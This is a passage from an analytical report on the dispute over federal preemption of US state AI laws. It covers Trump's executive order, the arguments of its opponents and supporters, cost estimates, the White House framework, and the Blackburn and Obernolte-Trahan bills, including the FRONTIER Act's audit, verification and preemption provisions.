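The order instructs two of Trump's advisers to draft a federal statute for Congress to consider, so Trump could argue that he and Lieu want the same thing. Lieu objects to the pressure the order puts on state AI laws in the meantime, after Congress passed up two chances in 2025 to override them.

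Schatz and Beyer defend the states mainly because Congress has yet to set federal rules for AI. Schatz said Congress has a responsibility to get AI right, but that states must not be penalised for acting "in the meantime". Beyer wants states to keep their powers until federal action "ensures" that AI is safe and responsible, a condition that not every federal law would meet. Sara Jacobs also wants Congress to write the rules, but said "we can't wait" for it to do so.

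April McClain Delaney argued that states play an important role in shaping the policies that drive American competitiveness, and that businesses do better when sensible laws guide their decisions. That reason for having state laws would still apply after Congress acts. In a statement from his office, Sen. Chris Murphy talked mainly about harms. He wants states to be able to protect families from job losses, addictive chatbots, higher utility bills and loneliness.

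These differences matter little while the only question is repeal. Lieu joined Beyer, Jacobs and McClain Delaney in signing the November letter, which praised states as laboratories. But they would matter if Congress took up a national law. Lieu's argument gives no reason to keep a state law once Congress has acted, while McClain Delaney's does. For Beyer, it would depend on how strong the federal rules were.

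### Republican opponents

Several Republican governors objected to the order on similar grounds. Three days before the signing, DeSantis wrote that an executive order "doesn't/can't preempt state legislative action", though Congress could in theory. That is close to Lieu's position. Axios' *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order* (2025) reported that DeSantis had also objected to Congress blocking state rules without a "coherent regulatory scheme" of its own. His Florida proposal included parental controls, data privacy and limits on using a person's likeness without consent. According to Governing, he doubted that the order was aimed at laws like these.

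Governor Spencer Cox of Utah said he would have preferred an order that did not try to bar state laws. In a post quoted by Michigan Public (2025), he argued that the country could extend its lead in AI while states helped protect children and families. Neither governor opposes AI development, nor did the Republican governors who objected to the moratorium in June 2025. In their letter, Ivey, Dunleavy and colleagues endorsed Trump's vision of American AI dominance and asked congressional leaders to let states be "laboratories of democracy", a phrase House Democrats used five months later.

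In March 2026, after the Utah memo, 50 Republican state legislators wrote to Trump that they were "deeply concerned" about White House officials pressing lawmakers to abandon AI safety bills. They argued that state-led efforts were consistent with conservative principles. One signatory, Thad Claggett of Ohio, told Axios that Congress finds it very difficult to deal with new technology and that he would keep working on his own bill, which would deny AI systems legal personhood. The legislators were objecting to pressure on their bills, which is not quite the same as asking Congress to repeal the order.

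Republicans in Congress were much quieter. Power 107's *GOP lawmakers silent on Trump’s EO punishing state AI guardrails* found that, by the afternoon after the signing, no Republican member of Congress who had been wary of AI had condemned the order. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, who had called preemption in the defence bill "a terrible provision", was silent, as were Senator Ron Johnson and Representatives Chip Roy and Thomas Massie. Marsha Blackburn, who had led the amendment against the 2025 moratorium, supported Trump's call for federal standards to protect "kids, creators, consumers, and conservatives".

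Beyer said on the day Trump signed the order that he was exploring legislation with members of both parties, but no Republican was an original cosponsor of the House or Senate bill. Republicans probably find it easier to oppose a clause in a bill than an order Trump has already signed.

### The exception for child safety

The order's defenders have a good reply to part of this case, because Section 8 tells Trump's advisers to exempt state child-safety laws from the federal law they propose. If Congress enacted that exemption, the sponsors' most powerful example, the death of a teenager who had used a chatbot, would be little argument for repeal.

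But the exception would help only one of the four laws above. The California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier developers are about catastrophic risks, and section 8 does not list such risks among its exceptions. In March 2026, Axios considered the California and New York laws the most likely first targets.

Even Adam's Law gets only limited protection. *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI*, a legal analysis by the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), an advocacy group, points out that the exception applies only to the legislative recommendation, so it would not prevent a lawsuit or a loss of funding. The order requires the commerce secretary to consult several White House advisers, but no child-safety experts, about the list of onerous laws. NCOSE was still relieved that the order did not penalise every state AI law, and it urged its supporters to lobby the two departments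 for a narrow reading.

The White House may also have narrowed the exception when it published its legislative framework. Carson (2026), in *How the AI Framework Breaks Trump's Promise to Kids, Artists and Communities*, objects that the framework asks Congress to spare only "generally applicable laws protecting children". Carson, a former congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reads this as leaving out laws written specifically for AI. On that reading, a state could still ban people from sharing child sexual abuse material, but it could not require a company to test a chatbot for risks to children before releasing it. Adam's Law requires a risk assessment before release.

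If Carson is right, the White House recommended less protection for children than section 8 calls for. No state or parent could sue to enforce section 8's promise, because under section 9 the order creates no enforceable rights. Section 8 also doesn't bind Congress, which could preempt child-safety laws whatever the advisers recommend.

The exception therefore removes little of the legal risk to these laws. Political support may protect the child-safety laws more than the exception does. The California Senate passed its version of SB 1119 by 39 votes to 0, and a lawsuit against a law named after Adam Raine would be hard to justify to the public. The frontier laws lack this protection, although the near-unanimous votes in Illinois suggest that they are not especially partisan.

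## The administration's case for the order

The order's supporters think the state laws themselves are the danger. They argue that differing rules slow American AI companies down, and that a few states are in effect regulating the whole country. In the Federal Register text, Trump presents the order as a stopgap until Congress acts, so supporters also have to show that the problem can't wait for Congress.

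### Fifty sets of rules

Working out what a new law requires costs a small company about as much as a large one. A large company can spread that cost over more sales, which is presumably why Trump says the patchwork of state laws is hardest on start-ups. The Fortune opinion article *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) adds that the largest technology companies have compliance departments bigger than entire start-ups. Laws meant to restrain those companies may therefore protect them from competition.

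Engine, a group that lobbies for start-ups, argues in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that the main burden is the inconsistency between state laws, not any single rule. A company with users in a dozen states may have to learn a dozen sets of obligations.

Some of the best-known laws largely spare small companies, though. New York's RAISE Act, for example, places the greatest burden on the biggest developers. Engine replies that standards written for the largest developers still affect the start-ups that build on their models. That could happen if developers pass their costs on to start-ups, but Engine gives no figures.

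Large companies seem to cope with the patchwork of state laws. Bryan McGowan of the accounting firm KPMG said that most of them build their compliance around recognised standards, such as the federal government's AI Risk Management Framework, rather than tailoring it to each state. S&P Global's *Companies face compliance limbo as Trump administration targets state AI laws* (2026) also quotes him as saying that KPMG has not significantly changed its own approach since 2023. His evidence weakens the claim that the patchwork is holding back the whole industry, but it does not show that a company with five employees can cope as well.

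### One state's rules for the whole country

Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argue that companies operating nationwide are "effectively bound by the most restrictive state laws". The White House objects that the strictest states would then dictate national policy. Texans would live under rules written by California legislators whom they could not vote out.

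In February 2026 two House Republicans, Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, asked the Commerce Department to put their states' AI laws on its list. They warned that the RAISE Act would make New York a "de facto national regulator", S&P Global reported.

This argument is in tension with the complaint about fifty sets of rules. If companies follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, they follow only one set, and their objection is to how strict it is. Some companies like this result. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law on frontier developers and, according to Engine, called this a kind of "reverse federalism", because the largest states end up writing the rules for the whole market. Following the strictest state fails only if two states make demands that no single product can meet.

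### The "truthful outputs" argument

The White House also argues that some state laws force AI companies to deceive consumers. A hypothetical hiring model shows how the argument works.

Suppose a software company sells employers a model that estimates each applicant's chance of staying in a job for a year. Assume its scores are accurate, so about 70% of the people who score 70% do stay. An employer interviews everyone who scores 70% or more, which includes 50 of 100 applicants from group A and 30 of 100 from group B.

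The state then makes the company liable for unequal outcomes. To avoid a lawsuit, the company adds ten percentage points to every group B score, and 50 applicants from each group now get an interview. The administration's reasoning would go like this:

1. An applicant with a 62% chance of staying now has a score of 72%, which the company knows is wrong.
2. The employer relies on that score, so the company has deceived its customer.
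3. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices.
4. The company cannot obey both laws, so the federal law displaces the state one.

The main weakness is in the first step, because a rule against unequal outcomes does not require anyone to falsify a score. The company could remove an input that works as a stand-in for race. Illinois already bars employers from using applicants' zip codes as such a stand-in (Hayden 2026, *Patchwork or Consensus?*). The new scores might be less accurate, but they would be honest estimates. Or the company could adjust the scores and tell the employer, so that the employer is not deceived.

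A practice can also be unlawful even when it is based on accurate information. In *Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that the Los Angeles water and power department discriminated against female employees by making them pay more than men into its pension fund, even though women do live longer on average. Likewise, a state that restricts how employers use a model's predictions is regulating how they treat applicants, and it doesn't have to dispute the predictions' accuracy.

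The Colorado law that Trump named targeted discrimination. Its sponsor's *Senate Floor Amendment* (Rodriguez, 2024) defined algorithmic discrimination in terms of "unlawful differential treatment or impact". Reason Foundation objects in *Colorado’s attempt to regulate AI harms innovation, won’t protect consumers* that the law still went beyond the state's existing rules. In most Colorado discrimination cases the plaintiff must prove intent, whereas under the AI law a statistical gap could be enough. This is a fair complaint about the law's scope, and companies would have had to look for gaps they never intended, but it doesn't show that the law required false outputs.

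Colorado also replaced that law, the argument's main target, in May 2026. The argument is weak against Texas's law, under which, as Hayden notes, unequal outcomes alone do not prove an intent to discriminate. Trump's other example was "Black George Washington", a reference to historically inaccurate pictures that Google's Gemini produced in 2024. Google's design choices, not a state law, caused those inaccuracies.

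### Competition with China

Trump says that without one federal standard "China will easily catch us in the AI race". The Fortune article argues that Chinese companies work under a single national framework while American founders waste engineers' time on contradictory rules. It concedes that Beijing's approach is hardly light-touch. By this reasoning, China's advantage is uniformity, which even a strict national law would give American companies. Trump also wants the rules to be light, and the White House objects to restrictions that foreign competitors do not face.

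It is harder to tell how much state laws slow American companies down. Laws that require safety frameworks probably don't delay the major developers much, since those companies already had such frameworks. The administration also accepts some delay when it makes the decision itself. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that the administration has held back or limited some of the newest models over national-security concerns. The dispute is therefore partly about whether the states or the federal government should decide when to slow a company down.

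### The National Policy Framework

On March 20, 2026, the White House published the proposal for Congress that section 8 of the order called for. "We need one national policy," Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said in Fox News' *White House unveils its first federal AI framework*. The National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence is a short list of recommendations with no legal force. The White House arranged them under seven subjects:

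- **Children.** Congress should give parents more control over privacy and screen time, and require age checks, such as a parent's confirmation, on AI services that minors are likely to use. Those services should also have features that reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm.
- **Communities.** Data centres should not raise households' electricity bills, and developers should get federal permits faster. National security agencies should have the technical skill to understand frontier models.
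- **Creators.** Courts, not Congress, should decide whether training a model on copyrighted work is legal. Congress should consider protecting people against unauthorised AI copies of their voice or likeness.
- **Free speech.** Congress should stop federal officials from pressing AI companies to change content for partisan reasons, and let people seek redress if they do.
- **Innovation.** Congress should set up regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test products under relaxed rules. It should not create a new AI regulator.
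- **Workers.** Existing education and training programmes should include AI.
- **State laws.** Congress should preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens".

In its announcement, *President Donald J. Trump Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026), the White House listed only the first six as objectives. It treated preemption separately, as the condition for the rest to succeed.

Under the seventh heading, the White House says states should not regulate AI development, which it calls inherently interstate. It says they also should not unduly burden people who use AI for something that would be lawful without it, or penalise a developer because someone else used its model to break the law. States would keep their general laws against fraud and harm to consumers and children, their zoning powers over where companies build data centres, and control over their own governments' use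 of AI.

A ban on regulating development would probably displace the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. The limit on burdening lawful uses is harder to interpret. *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, an analysis from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, asks whether the limit would cover AI decisions about jobs and health care. An employer may lawfully reject applicants without AI, so the limit might apply to a state rule on AI hiring tools.

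The order's supporters can use the framework to partly answer the charge that Trump would remove protections without replacing them, because in it the White House asks Congress to impose some duties on companies to protect children. The framework offers much less on catastrophic risk. CSET points out that the framework's only recommendation on frontier models is for agencies to understand them and plan for national-security concerns. CSET suspects that the administration would like Congress to stop states from regulating AI development and to leave it unregulated at the federal level too.

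House Speaker Mike Johnson and Senator Cruz backed the framework, according to Lawfare, and members of Congress have since drafted bills that would enact parts of it. Even Senator Cantwell said the framework "identifies key areas to address".

### How many state AI laws there are

The White House supports its patchwork argument by citing the more than 1,000 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025, but most bills fail. By November 21, 2025, states had enacted 136 of 1,136 bills, according to *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) by the tracking firm MultiState. S&P Global later cited the firm's full-year figure of 145 enacted laws, up from 99 in 2024.

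Other totals for 2025 differ widely because groups define "AI law" differently. The Transparency Coalition (2025), an advocacy group, had counted 73 by late October, while Brennen's centre at New York University counted 159 for the year.

Far fewer of these laws impose duties on AI companies. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*, a year-end review of 144 laws, found that 67 dealt with deepfakes and 22 applied only to government use of AI. Just 28 contained specific mandates for private developers or deployers. Hayden's memo, published by the conservative Institute for Family Studies, reported a similar result over three years. *From Proposal to Passage*, by the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, counted only laws with direct or indirect implications for private developers and deployers.

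| Who counted | Years | All AI laws | Laws affecting private developers or deployers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | 2025 | 144 | 28 |
| Hayden | 2023–2025 | 276 | 33, in 12 states |
| Future of Privacy Forum | 2023–2025 | Not counted | 27, in 14 states |

Hayden concludes that this "hardly constitutes a dangerous 'patchwork'". He rejects the claim by David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, that fifty states are going in fifty directions, and argues that legislators mostly share the same concerns. His figure of 33 may be somewhat low, because he also counts 69 consumer-protection laws in 28 states, and some of those outside the 33 probably still affect businesses that use AI. But even twice 33 would be a small fraction of the number of bills the White House cites.

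Deepfake laws add a lot to the totals but put little burden on developers, since most of them punish people who make or share the fakes. They are also popular in Republican-controlled states, which enacted 37 of the 64 deepfake laws in Ballotpedia's mid-year count, *State of Deepfake Legislation* (2025).

States had enacted 109 AI laws by July 1, 2026, compared with 121 by the same date a year earlier. These totals can't settle the argument by themselves, because one broad law in a large state may cost companies more than dozens of narrow ones. The trend in broad laws favours the order's critics. Legislators had already moved away from broad laws like Colorado's in 2025, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025), and Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination in 2026. New York is an exception, since its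 Senate passed a Colorado-style bill in the 2026 session.

The supporters' complaint is strongest for chatbots. Brennen counted 14 new laws on companion chatbots in the first half of 2026, eight of them in Republican-controlled states. Oregon lets individuals sue. According to Engine, Tennessee made it a felony to knowingly train an AI system to do ordinary things such as simulate human conversation. Republican-backed bills are more likely to require strict age verification, so a chatbot company may need to check users' ages in one state but not in another.

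However, many of these laws are meant to protect children, so section 8's child safety exception covers much of the area where state rules are diverging fastest.

### What the state laws cost

The best-documented estimate comes from privacy law. California commissioned economists to assess new rules under its Consumer Privacy Act, including rules on automated decisions about jobs, housing and credit. Rinehart (2025) describes their method in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. The economists assumed that programmers would need 240 to 360 hours to build the required notices and a way for consumers to opt out. At $91.14 an hour, that would cost each business $21,874 to $32,810 in the first year. A risk assessment would take another 120 hours and cost $6,768. In later years, costs would fall to between 15%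 and 30% of the first-year figure.

Across all businesses, the economists expected first-year costs of $835 million for the automated-decision rules, $207 million for risk assessments and $2 billion for cybersecurity. Crenshaw and Richards' figure of nearly $16,000 a year for a small California business also combines the automated-decision rules with privacy and cybersecurity requirements, so it overstates the cost of regulating AI.

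Rinehart thinks the official figures are too low, partly because small companies would have to hire outside help at higher rates. As a check, he asked three chatbots to act as a compliance officer. The estimates for the automated-decision rules were 450 to 730 hours from Claude and Grok, and 80 to 300 from ChatGPT. He admits that all such estimates are "heroic", and a chatbot's guess is poor evidence of what companies spend. He also acknowledges that the costs might be justified.

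The larger estimates rest on weaker evidence. The Common Sense Institute (2025), a free-market think tank, estimated that Colorado's 2024 law would cost the state about 40,000 jobs and nearly $7 billion in economic output in 2030. It assumed that the law would raise production costs by 1% in six industries and entered that figure into an economic model. The institute said it chose 1% partly because little data was available. The model estimates the effects of a 1% increase, but it doesn't test whether the law would have caused one.

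To estimate the law's effect on AI developers, the institute used research on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which found that the average amount invested in a venture-capital deal fell by 39.6%. The institute calculated that the same drop in Colorado would mean 764 fewer jobs. It then assumed a cut of about 40% in the whole technology sector's contribution to growth, which raised the loss to 30,359 jobs and $5.5 billion in GDP. The larger figures are the ones that spread, including to a Colorado Sun opinion article, *Colorado’s AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* (2026), which rounded them and blamed the law for helping to start an exodus of technology companies. The law never took effect, so any companies that left did so in anticipation of it.

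Crenshaw and Richards extended the Colorado study to the whole country. They estimated that similar rules nationwide could mean the loss of up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in GDP by 2030. They said the institute "projects" a 1% fall in productivity, but the institute assumed that figure, taking it from a Florida study by the James Madison Institute that had also assumed it. The Florida study is the source of another widely quoted figure, a loss of $38 billion a year.

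The biggest number comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which, according to CFO Dive, lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google. Its *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) estimates that preemption would improve the federal budget by $600 billion over ten years. Nearly all of this is extra tax revenue, based on a forecast that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035. CCIA credits the entire increase to preemption, which implies that AI would add nothing to the economy while state laws remained. CCIA also warns that state laws will conflict, but does not name two laws that a company could not obey together.

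The App Association (2025), which represents small software companies, cites an EU-funded study in which compliance made up about 17% of the cost of building a regulated AI system. According to S&P Global, the association has also conceded that the full economic impact of the patchwork of state laws "remains uncertain".

Critics can fairly object that these estimates cover only costs. The Common Sense Institute says it generally left out effects on consumers, so its total doesn't include the benefit to a person who avoids an unfair loan refusal. Anthony Habayeb, who runs the AI governance company Monitaur, told S&P Global that early research links spending on governance to better revenue and margins. His company depends on that spending, so he has an interest too.

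More fundamentally, none of these studies measures how much the differences between state AI laws have cost companies. The California and Colorado figures are estimates of what one state's rules would cost, and a national law with the same duties would cost a company in that state about as much. For the effect on start-up investment, the institute could draw only on the privacy-law research. That research is an odd fit for an argument against a patchwork of state laws, because the GDPR is a single regulation that applies across the European Union.

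## The case for a national AI law passed by Congress

Neither Trump's order nor the GUARDRAILS Act would give AI companies a national rule to follow. A third group, with members in both parties, argues that only Congress can set one, by passing a new law.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who defended the 2025 moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, argued for a national law in a Bloomberg Government opinion article, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the risks of AI cross state lines and that the rules must be "durable enough to survive changes in Congress, administrations, and political priorities". An executive order does not meet that standard because the next president can revoke it. In their view, a law lasts only if both parties write it.

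Supporters of a national law disagree about how much state law should survive. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal law would help only if it were "a unifying, preemptive statute". The Center for American Progress (2025) accepts preemption in some cases, so long as it is narrow and comes with strong federal protections. Andy Jung (2026) of the think tank TechFreedom argues in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that overriding state AI laws will take a bipartisan compromise, whatever the White House does.

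### Blackburn's "one rulebook"

Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had led the amendment against the 2025 moratorium, made the first proposal. On December 19, 2025, eight days after Trump signed his order, she published a summary of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. The bill would "codify" the order and create one rulebook for AI, according to her office's *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). She contrasted this with "AI amnesty", her term for freeing companies from state rules without imposing federal ones.

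Her draft text followed in March 2026. According to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026*, it covers consumer safety, children, the liability of online platforms and intellectual property. It would therefore require much more of companies than the order, which requires nothing of them.

Blackburn's bill may also displace fewer state laws than its name suggests. In IAPP's *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights*, Brenda Leong of the law firm ZwillGen pointed to section 1701, which preserves "generally applicable" state laws, and said that state rules on bias audits and automated decisions would probably survive. Reed Smith's *Federal AI activity and the growing tension over state preemption* describes the bill as a federal floor that would displace state laws only where they conflict with it. If these readings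 are right, the bill would codify Trump's order but leave in place the kind of state law he criticized in the order.

A court might disagree with Leong. The White House's March framework also used the phrase "generally applicable", and Brad Carson read it as excluding laws written specifically for AI. If a court read section 1701 the same way, the section would protect a state's ordinary discrimination law but not a statute on AI hiring tools.

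### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, on June 4, 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that two more Democrats and two more Republicans joined them. Blackburn's draft covers many kinds of harm, while the strictest duties in the Obernolte-Trahan draft apply to the few companies that build frontier models.

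The draft would require large developers to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits, and would bar them from retaliating against whistleblowers. Each would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body with a federal licence to judge whether the developer's safeguards are good enough. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small office in the Commerce Department, would run the system. The draft would raise the center's authorised budget from $15 million to $100 million a year, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

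In return, Section 121 would impose a three-year ban on state and local laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. States could still regulate models once companies put them to use. They would also keep their general laws, and injured people could still sue under common law.

Trahan's office named two California laws that would be overridden, the first entirely and the second in part. The first requires developers of any size to publish summaries of their training data. The second requires large AI services to mark the images, audio and video they generate.

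The sponsors were less direct about the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" them, and left them off its list of laws to preempt. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override them. That is hard to reconcile with section 121, because a duty to assess a model's catastrophic risks before release looks like a rule about development. "Federalize" more plausibly meant that Congress would copy the three laws into federal law and stop states from applying their own, though state attorneys general could help enforce the federal version.

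### Opposition to the June draft

The House Democrats' AI commission rejected the draft within hours, saying that it "does not meet the enormity" of the task, as quoted in McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed it.

J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen called the Obernolte-Trahan draft "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating". In *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*, the group objected that oversight would pass to a federal government that had repeatedly failed to enact meaningful protections. The draft would itself have enacted such protections, but the worry about enforcement is harder to dismiss, because the Commerce Department would have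 supervised the developers, and Trump's order assigns the same department to list the state laws he considers onerous.

Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, told the Washington Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" and traded away state laws on child safety, civil rights and consumer protection "for nothing in return". The first remark describes the draft well, but the second does not, because the draft would have made licensed verification a new duty and left in place state laws on how companies use AI. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, welcomed the attempt but wanted the states to keep leading.

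The broadest protest came from state legislators, more than 200 of whom asked Congress on June 16 to remove the preemption. They warned that a freeze would limit their ability to act while AI advanced quickly. The group consisted of 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Some Massachusetts legislators also told Trahan that a federal framework could severely weaken the state's data privacy protections. Her office replied that generally applicable privacy laws would remain in force.

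Trahan's office answered the charge that states would be shut out by saying that state attorneys general could receive developers' non-public reports and bring cases, so the federal government would not be "a single point of failure". It defended the three-year limit as a way to make Congress revisit the subject. On June 9, Trahan said she would not have started "if I didn't believe that something needs to happen this year" and signalled that she would accept changes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026).

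### What the FRONTIER Act asks of developers

Seven weeks later, on July 23, the same six members introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act, H.R. 9925, a shorter bill made from the parts of the draft that concern the Commerce Department. It sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below. The bill counts money over the previous 36 months.

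| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially changed model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for an annual independent audit; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
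| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Retain a licensed verification organisation for continuing assessment |

An auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own framework, while a verifier checks whether the framework and the safeguards are adequate. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines them as adequate if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer that follows a weak framework could therefore pass the audit but should fail the verification.

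A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, initially for up to 45 days and then for renewable 90-day periods. Breaking such an order could cost a developer $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring up to ten years in prison. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk by any other route.

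These powers go well beyond New York's RAISE Act, under which the largest penalty is $3 million per violation. But the bill is less strict than the June draft. It requires one audit a year, while Tech Times reported that the draft required two. It also requires verification only for "very large" developers, rather than for every "large" one.

State attorneys general could still bring cases, but they would have less independence than Trahan implied in her June answer. If the US attorney general sues over the same verification failures, the state's case stops while the federal one is pending. An administration that disliked a state's lawsuit could therefore pause it by filing its own.

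### Section 9(b) and its savings clauses

Section 9(b), the part that overrides state law, would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that puts "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification of how developers manage those risks, and reporting of safety incidents.

The word "new" is ambiguous. It could mean obligations that a state creates after the federal law passes, in which case California's SB 53 would survive, or obligations beyond the federal ones, whenever the state created them. The ban on enforcing such laws as well as adopting them favours the second reading. So does the sponsors' account in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which states that the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act.

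Section 9(c) contains the savings clauses, which list what the override leaves alone. States could still:

- apply general laws that do not target AI developers;
- regulate companies and people who use AI, through consumer, civil rights, criminal or privacy law, provided they add no duties on how developers build, test or release models;
- pass laws specifically to protect minors from harm by AI systems, including age checks and parental controls;
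- set rules for their own governments' purchase and use of AI.

The third clause addresses Carson's complaint about the White House framework, because it covers child-safety laws written for AI. California's Adam's Law on companion chatbots would almost certainly stand. The state's law on training-data summaries, which the June draft would have displaced, would probably stand too, because it is not about catastrophic risk. State protections for whistleblowers also fall outside the three areas.

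The sponsors say they narrowed the preemption after the June draft, and it does cover fewer subjects. But the June draft's preemption would have lasted three years, while section 9 has no end date, so states would permanently lose authority over the subjects it covers.

The override also covers some companies that have no duties under the bill. Section 9(b) protects anyone who builds an AI model, not only frontier developers. The first two areas concern catastrophic risk, which the bill defines by reference to frontier models, but the third covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model". Suppose thieves steal a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, half the federal threshold. The bill would not require the developer to tell anyone, and a state could not pass an AI law requiring it, although a general data-breach law might still apply. The Commerce Department could widen this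 gap, because the bill lets it raise the thresholds but not lower them.

The states would also lose power under a provision outside section 9. Licensed verifiers would be immune from suit under state and federal law if a catastrophe resulted from a model they had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. People harmed because a verifier was careless could not sue it.

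Reactions were more favorable than in June. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that works on technology policy, endorsed the bill, according to Capitol Releases, which republishes congressional announcements. Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it an improvement but still objected to the preemption and to the lack of a channel for whistleblowers to report violations. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by his office, Rep. Jay Obernolte defended a single standard, saying it would give developers "clear rules of the road."

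### From a ceiling to a floor

On November 19, 2026, Trahan yielded to the main objection by releasing a new summary that changes section 9(b) to floor preemption, under which the federal law would set a minimum and states could keep more protective laws. She had not published the full text by November 29, when Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) described the change.

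The FRONTIER Act requires large developers to have an audit every year. Suppose, for example, that Massachusetts required one every six months and Ohio required one every two years.

| | July bill | November proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts (stricter) | Falls, because the second audit each year is a new obligation | Stands, so developers need two audits a year there |
| Ohio (weaker) | Probably falls, though on one reading it adds nothing new and may stand | Falls, and the yearly federal audit applies |

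Ohio's law matters little in either case, since a developer audited every year already satisfies it. The dispute is over Massachusetts's law. A federal floor would have the most effect in states with no frontier AI law, because their residents would gain the federal protections.

Deciding which law is "more protective" will not always be so easy. A state might require incident reports within 24 hours but only for deaths, while the federal rule allowed more time and covered more kinds of incident. Trahan's final text will have to specify whether courts compare the two laws as a whole or duty by duty.

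The Center for American Progress offers the Clean Air Act as a model because it sets a federal baseline and lets states adopt stronger protections. For new cars, however, only California may set its own emission standards, with federal permission, and other states may copy them. Congress could use the same arrangement for AI, which would limit companies to two sets of rules but give California the influence over other states that the order's supporters resent.

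For industry, a federal floor would defeat much of the purpose of a national law. CCIA, the trade group behind the $600 billion estimate, wants a single set of rules, but under a floor a developer would still have to follow the strictest state's law. A shared federal minimum might help CCIA's members by persuading some legislatures not to write their own laws, but states would remain free to do so. CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted in support of the July version, which offered companies more.

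### Where the bills stood in early December 2026

None of the three proposals had come close to becoming law. Blackburn's had been published as a draft in March, and Broadband Breakfast left it out of its late-November account of the fight over preemption. The June draft was never meant to pass as written, and the FRONTIER Act incorporated its central provisions.

The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee on the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), current to early September, lists no later action, so neither committee appears to have acted on the bill over the summer. Obernolte and Trahan both sit on an Energy and Commerce subcommittee, but neither has a leadership post on the full committee, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. By late November, Trahan was rewriting the bill's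 most disputed clause, with about six weeks left in the Congress.

By October, Senator Maria Cantwell had put forward a rival framework for frontier AI. The AI company Anthropic also circulated its own draft bill to lawmakers, which Politico published on October 16. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. Axios had predicted in June that if Democrats won the House, as they since have, their own framework would probably replace Trahan's deal as the basis for a federal law.

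### Whether a member can support both

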